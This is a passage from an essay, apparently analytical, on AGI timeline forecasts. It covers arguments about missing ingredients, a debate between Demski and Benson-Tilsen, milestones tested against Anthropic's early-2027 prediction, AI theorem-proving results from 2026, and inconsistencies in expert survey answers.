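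Patel had started from personal experience, but he went on to name a missing ability, continual learning, and to say what would count as having it. An AI would have to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. A video editor, for example, should after six months understand his preferences as well as a human editor would. He gave this a 50% chance by 2032. His reason for allowing seven years was that GPT-1, the first in OpenAI's series of language models, had appeared only seven years earlier. He also expected some warning, because companies would release poor versions of continual learning first. This is a rough basis for a rate, but readers can argue with it. (Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, put AGI itself about a decade away in an interview with Patel.)

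Some readers disputed this argument. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development, gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. He thought AI would by then be speeding up research, so an advance that would normally take until 2032 would come years earlier. He also described a clumsy substitute, in which a company retrains its model on its recent work every week, and later every day. Ryan Greenblatt thought that models already learned in roughly the way people do, but less well. In his view, they needed more examples and judged their own work less reliably, but were improving at both.

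The clumsy substitute illustrates a general weakness of the argument. In *Technology Forecasting*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that pessimists pick one way a technology could be developed and show that it is unlikely to work, even though only one of many ways has to succeed. Suppose there are three independent ways to get continual learning, each with a 30% chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A list of ten abilities that must all arrive can therefore make AGI look too distant if it ignores the several ways each ability might be achieved.

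Benson-Tilsen came closest to describing a full model. In his 2023 post he gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 or so years after that, with a median of about 2075. By AGI he meant a system that affects the world on a huge scale the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. He had not calculated these figures, and said he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI needed. To calculate them, he said he might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions, adjusted for how many people do original AI research over time.

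An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for several events to happen one after another at a steady average rate. If AGI needs k more ideas and each takes m years on average, the chance that all of them arrive within t years is

1 − e^(−t/m) × [1 + t/m + (t/m)²/2! + … + (t/m)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

The mixture allows for uncertainty about k. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AGI needs two more ideas or five. Her chance of having them all within ten years depends heavily on how fast she thinks such ideas come:

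| Average wait per idea | If two ideas are missing | If five are missing | Mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 36% | 1% | 18% |
| 4 years | 71% | 11% | 41% |
| 2 years | 96% | 56% | 76% |

Demski's argument suggests a rate near the bottom of the table. He counted two big changes within about four years in how companies trained language models. One was training on human ratings of the answers, which led to ChatGPT in 2022. The other was training on problems with checkable solutions, which led to the reasoning models of 2024. Benson-Tilsen thought AGI depended on a different kind of idea, one that comes from long struggle and that most people never have in their lives. He also thought the AI companies weren't working on such ideas, so speeding up their research wouldn't help much. Two people could accept the same formula and the same number of missing ideas and still disagree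 by decades, because they estimate the rate from different kinds of discovery.

Demski also questioned whether the list has to be complete. If AI systems become good enough at research to help find the remaining ideas, the later ones will come faster than the earlier ones. An Erlang distribution with a constant rate does not account for this speedup.

Someone who expects AGI to need a new approach also has to estimate how long that approach will take to mature. Late in 2025, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum called it extremely unlikely that any new approach could lead to AGI within seven years of being conceived. A reader pointed out that language models were an obscure line of research in 2018, and that few people then would have believed what they could do by 2025. The writer replied that those seven years had not produced AGI. That is true, but it is a single case, and researchers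 with a new approach today would start with far more computing power and better software.

### Limits that systems have since passed

Without a test agreed in advance, it is hard to tell whether AI has gained a missing ingredient. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. In 2022 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within a year GPT-4 could answer what happens to the object.

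That refutes LeCun's claim that a language model could not learn this fact. It doesn't refute his view that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, since answering a question about a table is much easier than clearing one. A single answer is also weak evidence of a general grasp of physics, and a fairer test would use many new situations. But LeCun had chosen the example to show what text could not teach. His recent examples, robots and cars, involve acting in the world and are better evidence for his view, but anyone who replaces a failed example should say how much its failure changed their mind.

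This problem also appears in a forecast based partly on ARC-AGI-2, a test made up of visual puzzles, a little like those in IQ tests, that nearly anyone can solve. In spring 2025 the same writer on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. The writer gave more than a dozen reasons, the first being that the best AI systems did badly on ARC-AGI-2 and its predecessor. The best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% by July 2026.

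Some readers were sceptical at the time. One pointed out that the designers of such tests choose tasks that current systems fail, so a low score soon after release is weak evidence of how long scores will stay low. Another guessed that scores might jump within a generation or two of models. The writer replied that the test was only a low bar. A high score would show incremental progress and several years of low scores would show slow progress, but no score, however high, could show that a system was AGI.

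By that standard, the low score in 2025 was not a sign that AGI was at least five years away. The prediction for 2030 may still come true, and the writer had other reasons for it, including slow progress in robotics and little visible effect on productivity. Even so, the jump to 92.5% should have changed the forecast. In the later post the writer put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Suppose someone starts at 0.1% and thinks the jump was ten times as likely if AGI is coming within seven years as if it isn't. Her estimate should rise to about 1%, which is still low enough for her to believe that AGI is far off.

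She could reply that the systems passed by methods that don't generalise. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, said that about half the tasks in the first version had a flaw that let a program find answers by brute-force search. Yudkowsky argued more broadly that if an AI did something impressive in 1974, it was probably because the task turned out to have an easy shortcut, since nobody then was good enough at AI to do it properly. In his 2023 post, Benson-Tilsen accepted that language models were surprisingly general, but thought people should also conclude that the tasks they did needed less general intelligence than they had seemed to.

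When systems passed the Winograd schema test, its creators made much the same reply, that the systems had used a shortcut instead of the ability being tested. If that is right, a system should do much worse on new tasks that need the same ability but don't allow the shortcut, and if it does well on those too, the reply is wrong.

But it would be unfair to judge missing-ingredient arguments only by the limits that systems have passed. People remember failed forecasts, so a list of them has the same fault that Aird found in the stories about Wright and Fermi. LeCun says nobody has yet built a car that can drive itself everywhere, although many people in the industry expected one years ago.

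Benson-Tilsen found it frustrating when readers asked him for specific tests, because he expected someone to meet the wording of a test and miss its point. He noted that people also rely on judgements they can't define precisely, for example when a court decides what someone intended. He still offered some tests. He would think AGI substantially nearer if a model produced new scientific concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and at about the same rate, in a field that needs them. He would also be very surprised if a system soon matched current language models after training on a thousand times less human data. When readers asked for the least impressive thing he expected AI not to do, much as Yudkowsky had asked his panel, he lowered the factor to three hundred. He didn't allow the small system to be trained on the internal workings of a large one, since the large one would already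 have used all the data.

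## How people become confident that AGI is near

Benson-Tilsen had often asked people who were sure AGI was coming soon to spell out their reasoning, and had mostly failed to get an answer he could follow. In 2025 he tried again in his debate with Demski, who had given about a 50% chance that by 2029 someone would build a general AI able to improve itself rapidly and without limit. Benson-Tilsen thought the kind of work OpenAI does had less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030. He reconstructed the usual argument for a near date like this:

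1. AI systems keep learning to do new tasks.
2. They may still do much worse at tasks that are truly novel or creative.
3. Current research will very soon produce systems that succeed at those too, because the pattern in step 1 will continue.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the other two, since AI could go on learning familiar kinds of task for years without learning a novel one. The argument needs another premise, and Benson-Tilsen suspected that different people relied on different ones. Some might think the tasks AI can do have been getting more novel and will continue to. Others might think uncreative AI is enough, because it will help human researchers build creative AI within a couple of years. Still others might reject step 2 and think current systems are already fully creative.

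These premises need different evidence. Supporting the first would require rating tasks by novelty and showing that the ratings rise over time. The second depends on how much AI speeds up research. Anyone could test the third now by giving current systems novel tasks. Someone who switches between the premises without noticing will think her view is better supported than it is, because she can answer each objection with a premise it doesn't address. Benson-Tilsen asked Demski to pick one. Demski mostly defended the first two, and conceded at the end that the second may depend on the first, since AI with no creativity might not lead to a surge in new ideas.

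### School grades and ceilings

Demski's opening argument compared language models with pupils:

| Model | Released | Writing level, in Demski's judgement | Months since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Elementary school | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Middle school | 8 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | High school | 16 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undergraduate, in every subject | 33 |
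| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Graduate school, in every subject | 12 |

If AI keeps improving at a similar pace, it will soon pass the best people in every field, and Demski thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around human level. But the gaps between the models vary fourfold, so the table doesn't show a steady pace to extrapolate. The grades also don't show how uneven the models' abilities are. Demski pointed out that GPT-4 did very well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, but made elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic.

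Benson-Tilsen replied that stopping near human level would not be a coincidence. Language models learn mostly from human-written text, so their progress could easily stall within the human range. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had written it.

He then argued that newer training methods had raised the limit on what AI can do. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write down in large quantities. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, and they can often recognise a better answer than they could have written. Training on problems with checkable solutions raises it further, because a program can confirm an answer that nobody would have found. This is a good reason to expect AI to pass human level at mathematics and programming, but a weaker one in fields where nobody can score the results.

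Demski also took the two changes of method, which came within about four years, as evidence that AI companies find a new approach when an old one stops yielding progress. If such changes arrive at random at an average rate of one every two years, the chance of at least one more within five years is 92%, of at least three 46%, and of at least five 11%. The forecast depends heavily on how many more changes are needed for AGI, which can't be inferred from the past changes. The rate is also very uncertain because it is estimated from only two events.

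Demski also concentrated his forecast before 2030 because he expected investment to reach a limit. The computation used in the largest training runs was growing about 3.55-fold a year, and he did not think investors could fund that growth beyond 2030 unless something extreme happened. If AGI had not arrived by then, he expected progress to slow and the chance of AGI in each later year to fall. Benson-Tilsen couldn't see why the forecast should jump from a few years to possibly decades with so little in between. The spending limit explains why the yearly chance should fall after 2030, but not why it should be high before then. Demski gave at most a 10% chance that larger training runs alone would produce superintelligence (AI that does almost anything better than people can) by mid-2030, so most of his probability had to come from new ideas.

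### Automating AI research first

Demski expected AI to help find them. He took from *AI 2027* the argument that AI can do so once it is good enough at programming and long tasks, even if its other abilities lag. He thought the field had always been slow to turn ideas into working systems. A professor might have a design for a mind that takes graduate students thirty years to build. If AI cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try all the untested designs and learn quickly from the failures, even if the AI contributed no ideas of its own. Assuming such tools existed within two years, Demski gave a 30% chance that people would build strongly superhuman AI a few years later.

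Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI would speed up research, but he doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that leads to AGI, because he thought the necessary ideas come from long struggle. One of their readers pointed out that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had made terrible decisions when researchers let it run a vending-machine business. He suspected that serious research requires the same ability to pursue a goal in a messy world. He said he would put at least 75% on a near date if AI became competent at this, and that a time horizon above 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind.

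At an earlier live discussion between the two men, someone Demski calls Mateusz compared the argument to whack-a-mole. The sceptic names a weakness of language models, the optimist thinks of a plausible fix, and the sceptic names another. After enough rounds, the optimist should expect weaknesses that nobody has named yet. On this view, confidence that AGI is near requires a general understanding of intelligence that covers all of them in advance.

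Demski answered that AI researchers can fail as often as they like. In AI safety, the first problem people miss in a superintelligent system might kill them, but a failed attempt to make AI more capable wastes only time and money. He also thought that researchers needed to fix only enough weaknesses for AI to fix the rest. Mateusz replied in the comments that unlimited attempts make eventual success likely, but the claim under discussion was a 60% chance by 2030 (another figure Demski had given). His objection seems right. To get a date, Demski also needed to estimate how many weaknesses remained and how long each would take to fix, or how soon AI would do the fixing.

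Near the end, Demski tried to work this out. He reasoned that AI would take off before 2030 only if one or two more changes of training method produced research assistants capable of major innovation, or if larger training runs did so before the money ran out around 2028. He wasn't sure that either was plausible, and he lowered his forecast from 50% to about 30%. He had just read two essays that argued against a near date, but no new AI system had prompted the change. His original 50% evidently hadn't come from working through these steps, and Yudkowsky would have expected that. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because Demski may have left out other ways AI could take off before 2030.

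### New theorems in 2026

Demski gave proving a new theorem as one example of a novel task. In 2025 he found that language models usually gave him a plausible proof with a basic error, typically assuming the conclusion. The errors were harder to spot in newer models' proofs, but they were still there.

AI has since proved new theorems that stood up to checking. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had refuted a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Erdős conjectured that among n points on a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians,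 and nine of them wrote a companion paper, according to noze's company blog post *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

OpenAI followed this with ten more results. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), each one resolves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. The results came with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, but noze noted that peer review had not started. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI said it had spent less than $2,000 on each problem, but not how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

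Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark that counts failures as well as successes. Each AI system gets the same 68 open problems and, by default, $300 to spend on each. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. AI solved 2 of the 68, or about 3%, in the fixed-budget run. Epoch AI reports Bloom's estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of that standard. The 3% may understate what the systems can do, because they had to write complete proofs in Lean, which is hard even for someone who already has the idea for the proof.

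Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, the results without formal proofs could contain errors. With a Lean proof, a reader can be confident that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the original problem, and mathematicians have to decide whether the result matters. The unit-distance proof has had that kind of human attention, but most of the 722 manuscripts can hardly have had it in the days since their release.

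Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls the results up to July an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. If step 2 of the near argument means that AI can't prove important new theorems, these results refute it. But Benson-Tilsen meant something narrower. His test requires AI to invent useful concepts, and he considered proving something new a much broader category. When a reader asked whether AI contributions to two other Erdős problems had changed his mind, he said they had changed it very little and were hard to evaluate.

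OpenAI says the unit-distance result has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science. By Benson-Tilsen's standard, it matters whether that work uses a new concept or only a clever construction. This can be hard to judge because, as *FrontierMath Erdős* notes, recombining known techniques can amount to legitimate research. Benson-Tilsen asked for new concepts before these results existed, so he isn't doing what Demski worried people would do, which was to keep redefining "creative" as whatever AI couldn't yet do.

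### No blockers and borrowed dates

People also become confident in a near date without using any of these arguments. Benson-Tilsen often met what he called the "no blockers" intuition, that researchers have removed the obstacles that once blocked AGI, so it could arrive at any time. He answered with his bridge analogy again, saying that a bridge doesn't stand up merely because nothing prevents it from standing.

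Kokotajlo gave Benson-Tilsen the counterexample of animal breeders, who get results without understanding genetics because things that grow tend to succeed unless something stops them. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders start with animals that already have working parts from evolution, and that AI researchers have no equivalent starting point. Training resembles breeding in that it produces working systems that nobody designed in detail. But it selects for success at tasks that people set, so the comparison supports a near date for AGI only if success at those tasks also produces general intelligence.

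Another defence is that so many people are trying to build AGI that one of them will succeed unless something very hard stands in the way. Benson-Tilsen thought this was partly true, but that people who argue this way often count future discoveries as present knowledge. They say that the field already understands enough, and when asked about a gap, they say that someone will fill it. The intuition that nothing very hard stands in the way has much the same weakness as the researcher's "I don't see how", discussed in the last section. Failing to think of an obstacle is good evidence that none exists only if the person would probably have noticed one.

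Other people take their date from those around them. Over several years, Demski found that his median date for superintelligence depended on whom he had talked to most recently. It was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo or Samuel Buteau. His dates did get earlier on average, and he could name reasons, including the reasoning models of 2024 and *AI 2027*. He entered the debate partly to see whether he could defend his current view or would change it again.

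Demski may have had two models and been unable to choose between them, so these swings don't show that he lacked one. He described his forecast as split between a scenario in which current AI is like the first aeroplanes and only needs time to improve, and one in which superintelligence takes longer. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by 2030 is 80% in the first scenario and 5% in the second. Someone who puts 70% of her weight on the first should say 57.5%, and someone who puts 30% on it should say 27.5%. These invented figures cover roughly the range of forecasts in the debate, from 60% down to 30%. If a conversation contains no new evidence, though, the weights shouldn't move that far.

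People who know little about AI can reasonably defer to those who know more, but the dates they borrow, like David's in the first section, are easy to mistake for independent estimates. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, so if Demski moves his date after reading it and again after talking to Kokotajlo, he may have counted much of the same reasoning twice.

### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025), written for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt made this prediction specific enough to check. He first had to decide how confident Anthropic was. It had written "we expect" in one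 statement but only that such systems "could emerge" in another, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had allowed in an essay that they could take much longer. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic gave its prediction a probability of about 50%.

He then asked what AI would have to be doing along the way. *AI 2027* has a comparable system arriving in September 2027, and he judged that AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had placed it in June 2025. That left 27 months of the scenario's progress to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so each stage had to take about 60% as long. His milestones describe work inside an AI company:

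| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | All or nearly all AI research and development |
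| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. His main reason was a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The trend pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours by the end of 2026, which is far short of automating research engineering. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March 2026 row. He also doubted that faster engineering would close the gap, estimating that engineers who worked ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only 70%. If he is right, this weakens Demski's hope that quick implementation would soon bring the missing ideas.

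AI has since moved faster than Greenblatt expected. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March. Greenblatt had halved METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own tasks. Half of 16 hours is a working day, so AI roughly met the March milestone for task length on time. AI also reached the threshold set by the reader who doubted that it could pursue goals, if he accepts METR's tasks as realistic. The June milestone would require a METR horizon of about 160 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

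The September milestone appears to have been missed. That month OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully. Anthropic said in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but people supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. These are the companies' own measurements, and the systems they describe are well short of AI that completes most tasks lasting many months.

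By then, Greenblatt had already raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) that he had underestimated AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was about twenty times as long. AI can write its own tests for these tasks and correct its work until it passes them, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. For example, Claude had written a C compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) almost entirely on its own.

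Greenblatt also gave AI the difficult AI research task of improving something that experts had already optimised. It made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of its time on small adjustments. Greenblatt thought this kind of judgement was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. Lean makes proofs easy to check, so the mathematics results of 2026 are also better evidence about work that is easy to check than about AI research, where testing an idea can require an expensive training run.

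Anthropic's prediction has not failed yet. Greenblatt would count it as clearly wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not automate AI research, most remote scientific work or most remote office jobs. He would not conclude much from that failure alone, since well-judged 50% forecasts are wrong half the time. He wanted Anthropic to publish milestones so that outsiders could test its reasoning before the deadline.

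## What experts' survey answers show about the thinking behind them

Demski worked through the steps of his forecast in public, which few forecasters do. Surveys reach far more people but mostly collect numbers, so readers have to infer the reasoning from how well the numbers fit together. Someone with a stable picture of AI progress should give much the same answer to two wordings of one question. Ana, from the first section, would read both answers off her curve. Chloe would consult her feelings each time, and the second wording might bring up a different feeling. If her answers were inconsistent, that would be evidence that she has no model, unless she was careless or took the questions to mean different things. But she could also give consistent answers without a model, by remembering what she said before.

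### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, first surveyed AI researchers in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 21% of those contacted. Most forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group forecast "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average probability reached 50% after 45 years for high-level machine intelligence, but only after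 122 years for full automation of labour.

Later surveys produced a similar gap. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and set their answers beside those from 2016 and 2022:

| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | All occupations, 10% chance | All occupations, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
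| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

In AI Impacts' fourth survey, which collected answers in December 2024 and appeared in 2026, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2042.

The two dates should be close, and if anything full automation should come first. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. In 2023 AI Impacts also told respondents to both questions to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself. Each respondent got only one of the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Many people would evidently have given a very different date if asked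 the other question.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggested some explanations. One is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so people who expect a war or a collapse might give occupations a later date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers from 2023. Respondents asked about the next 20 years put the chance at 34.7% on average for all tasks and 12.3% for all occupations. Disruption would explain the whole difference only if they thought it at least 65% likely within 20 years, since 35% of 34.7% is about 12%.

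Respondents may also have overlooked the instruction about adoption. Sarma and colleagues made that mistake as reviewers, describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Or respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected the job of AI researcher to be automated in 109 years, but every task to be automated in only 30. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 124 and 74 years. Neither misreading explains this odd result, because AI research involves little physical work and AI companies would be unlikely to wait decades to adopt a machine that did it better and more cheaply.

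The order of the questions may matter more. Before respondents gave a date for all occupations, they had given dates for four particular jobs and named another that they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a very hard job will probably give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures a typical one. In 2023 respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science, so many of them seem to have thought of work like their own. If this is the explanation, respondents put more thought into the later dates, and many who gave a date for "every task" hadn't considered the hardest tasks, which determine the date.

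The wording of a question even affects whether the same population of researchers seems confident that AGI is far off or fairly open-minded. When AI Impacts asked for the chance of automating all occupations within 20 years, at least half of the respondents said 2% or less. When it asked about every task, only about 15% said 4% or less, and the median answer was 30%. This matters for Yudkowsky's claim because it was about confident views.

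Respondents were also split in a way that the average dates don't show. Adamczewski found that when they gave the chance that all occupations could be automated by 2080 or 2100, their answers clustered near 0% and near 100%. The published date of 2116 is roughly an average of the two groups, and few respondents may have expected a date close to it. He proposed merging the questions about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, which has a median of 2073. This median is a reasonable summary if the answers are noisy guesses about one event, but not if respondents had two events in mind.

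### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

AI Impacts also asked its questions in two forms. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, or 10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence. Both kinds of answer are points on the same probability curve, so someone who puts the 50% date 20 years away should also give a 50% chance of the event happening within 20 years.

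In 2023, respondents who were asked when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years. Those who were asked how likely it was within 20 years gave a median of only 30%, and their median did not reach 50% until they were asked about 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted and averaged the curves, which put the 50% date 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. They don't know which is more accurate, so the published date of 2047 gives the two equal weight.

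In 2016 Grace and colleagues found an effect of this kind in all their questions about timing. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found it again in a 2019 survey, though they warn that the result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

This effect is harder to justify than the gap between tasks and occupations, because both groups are asked about the same event, with the same definition and assumptions. One possible cause is that people spread their answers over whatever scale they are given, so that part of the forecast comes from the form of the question. Someone asked for three probabilities may choose ones that rise from low to middling, and someone asked for three years may choose round numbers.

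Respondents could show this effect and still know something about AI progress. Forecasters of other subjects show similar differences, and someone with a rough causal picture like Ben's could easily answer 2033 to one version of a question and 2040 to another. But if changing the form of the question can double the predicted wait, any causal picture the respondents have constrains the date only loosely.

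### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute puts questions about AI to a standing panel, so it can compare the same people's answers across subjects and over time. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a record of unusual accuracy, such as finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament.

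The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI in April and May 2026 and reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

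The 2050 date does not account for the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Treating the experts' medians as one person's forecast and multiplying its probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional 50% date in the late 2050s.

Panellists were also predicting one another's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but thinks most of her colleagues will take ten years to admit it, should answer 2045. The institute itself confused the two kinds of forecast in a report that presented a forecast of opinion as a plain probability. A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, records the correction. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. An expert could be certain of that 23% and still think the scenario itself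 had almost no chance of happening.

These differences make 2050 hard to compare with AI Impacts' dates, because leaving out physical work should make the date earlier, while requiring a commercial product, a limited cost and a panel's agreement should make it later.

The panel's other answers allow a better test of coherence. Panellists also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months, but gave an eight-hour horizon a 50% chance only by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings, so even if "2030" means 1 January, each doubling would take about 29 months. Progress would therefore have to slow to a quarter of its pace as soon as 2026 ends. The superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and gave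 2028 as the date for eight hours, which implies a milder slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

The most likely explanation seems to be that many experts answered each question separately, raising the current figure a little for one and choosing a cautious round year for the other. Caution would also fit the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which says that recent results had outpaced most panellists' short-term forecasts. The two medians may come from different experts, and progress could slow as suddenly as the medians imply, but anyone who expected such a slowdown would need a reason for it to happen in 2027.

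### No model, carelessness or different questions

Respondents might give inconsistent answers because they have no model of progress, because they have one and answer carelessly, or because they think the questions are about different things. Different interpretations probably account for part of the gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. But different interpretations can't explain why asking for a year produces earlier dates than asking for a probability, since both questions are about the same event.

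Some respondents were careless. In 2023, 196 of the 2,778 gave probabilities that fell over time, such as a 40% chance that an event would have happened by 2033 but a 30% chance by 2043. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, but the effects of wording remained. Random mistakes would also scatter the dates in both directions, whereas these effects consistently make one group's dates later.

The absence of a model would explain both effects, and other survey results also suggest it. A third of the respondents in 2016 had thought "very little" or "a little" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Respondents' dates could be predicted from the region where they had been undergraduates, but not from their seniority or citations. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 44 years earlier than those who had studied in North America. In 2023,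 respondents who had studied in Asia still expected it 11 years earlier than everyone else. People in different regions may have seen different evidence, but they may also have absorbed the opinions of those around them, as David did.

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about the causes of progress, a more direct test of whether people have a causal picture. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have advanced over the past decade with half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. On average, they thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have reduced progress most. This sensible view suggests that many of them have a rough picture of what drives AI. But Grace and colleagues saw more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. A stronger test would be to ask each person how their own AGI date would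 change if an input were halved from now on.

A researcher could test the three explanations by asking the same respondent both the question about tasks and the question about occupations, then asking her why her two dates differ. If the respondent had been careless, she would correct one of the dates. If she had understood the questions differently, she would keep both dates and explain what an occupation requires beyond its tasks. If she had no model of progress, she would probably choose a date between the two. AI Impacts couldn't do this, because each respondent saw only one of the questions.

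Zhang and colleagues compared researchers' dates for AGI with their dates for nearer milestones. In 2019, they asked 289 researchers when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. They also asked each respondent about three of 22 nearer achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel or assembling any LEGO set. People with a general view of how fast AI is advancing should expect both kinds of event early or both late, but they found no statistically significant correlation between the two sets of dates.

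This is probably the best survey evidence for Yudkowsky's claim, though three milestones per person is a noisy measure, so a real correlation could have gone undetected. Someone could also reasonably think that a robot building LEGO has nothing to do with AGI, but they would then need some other basis for their AGI forecast.

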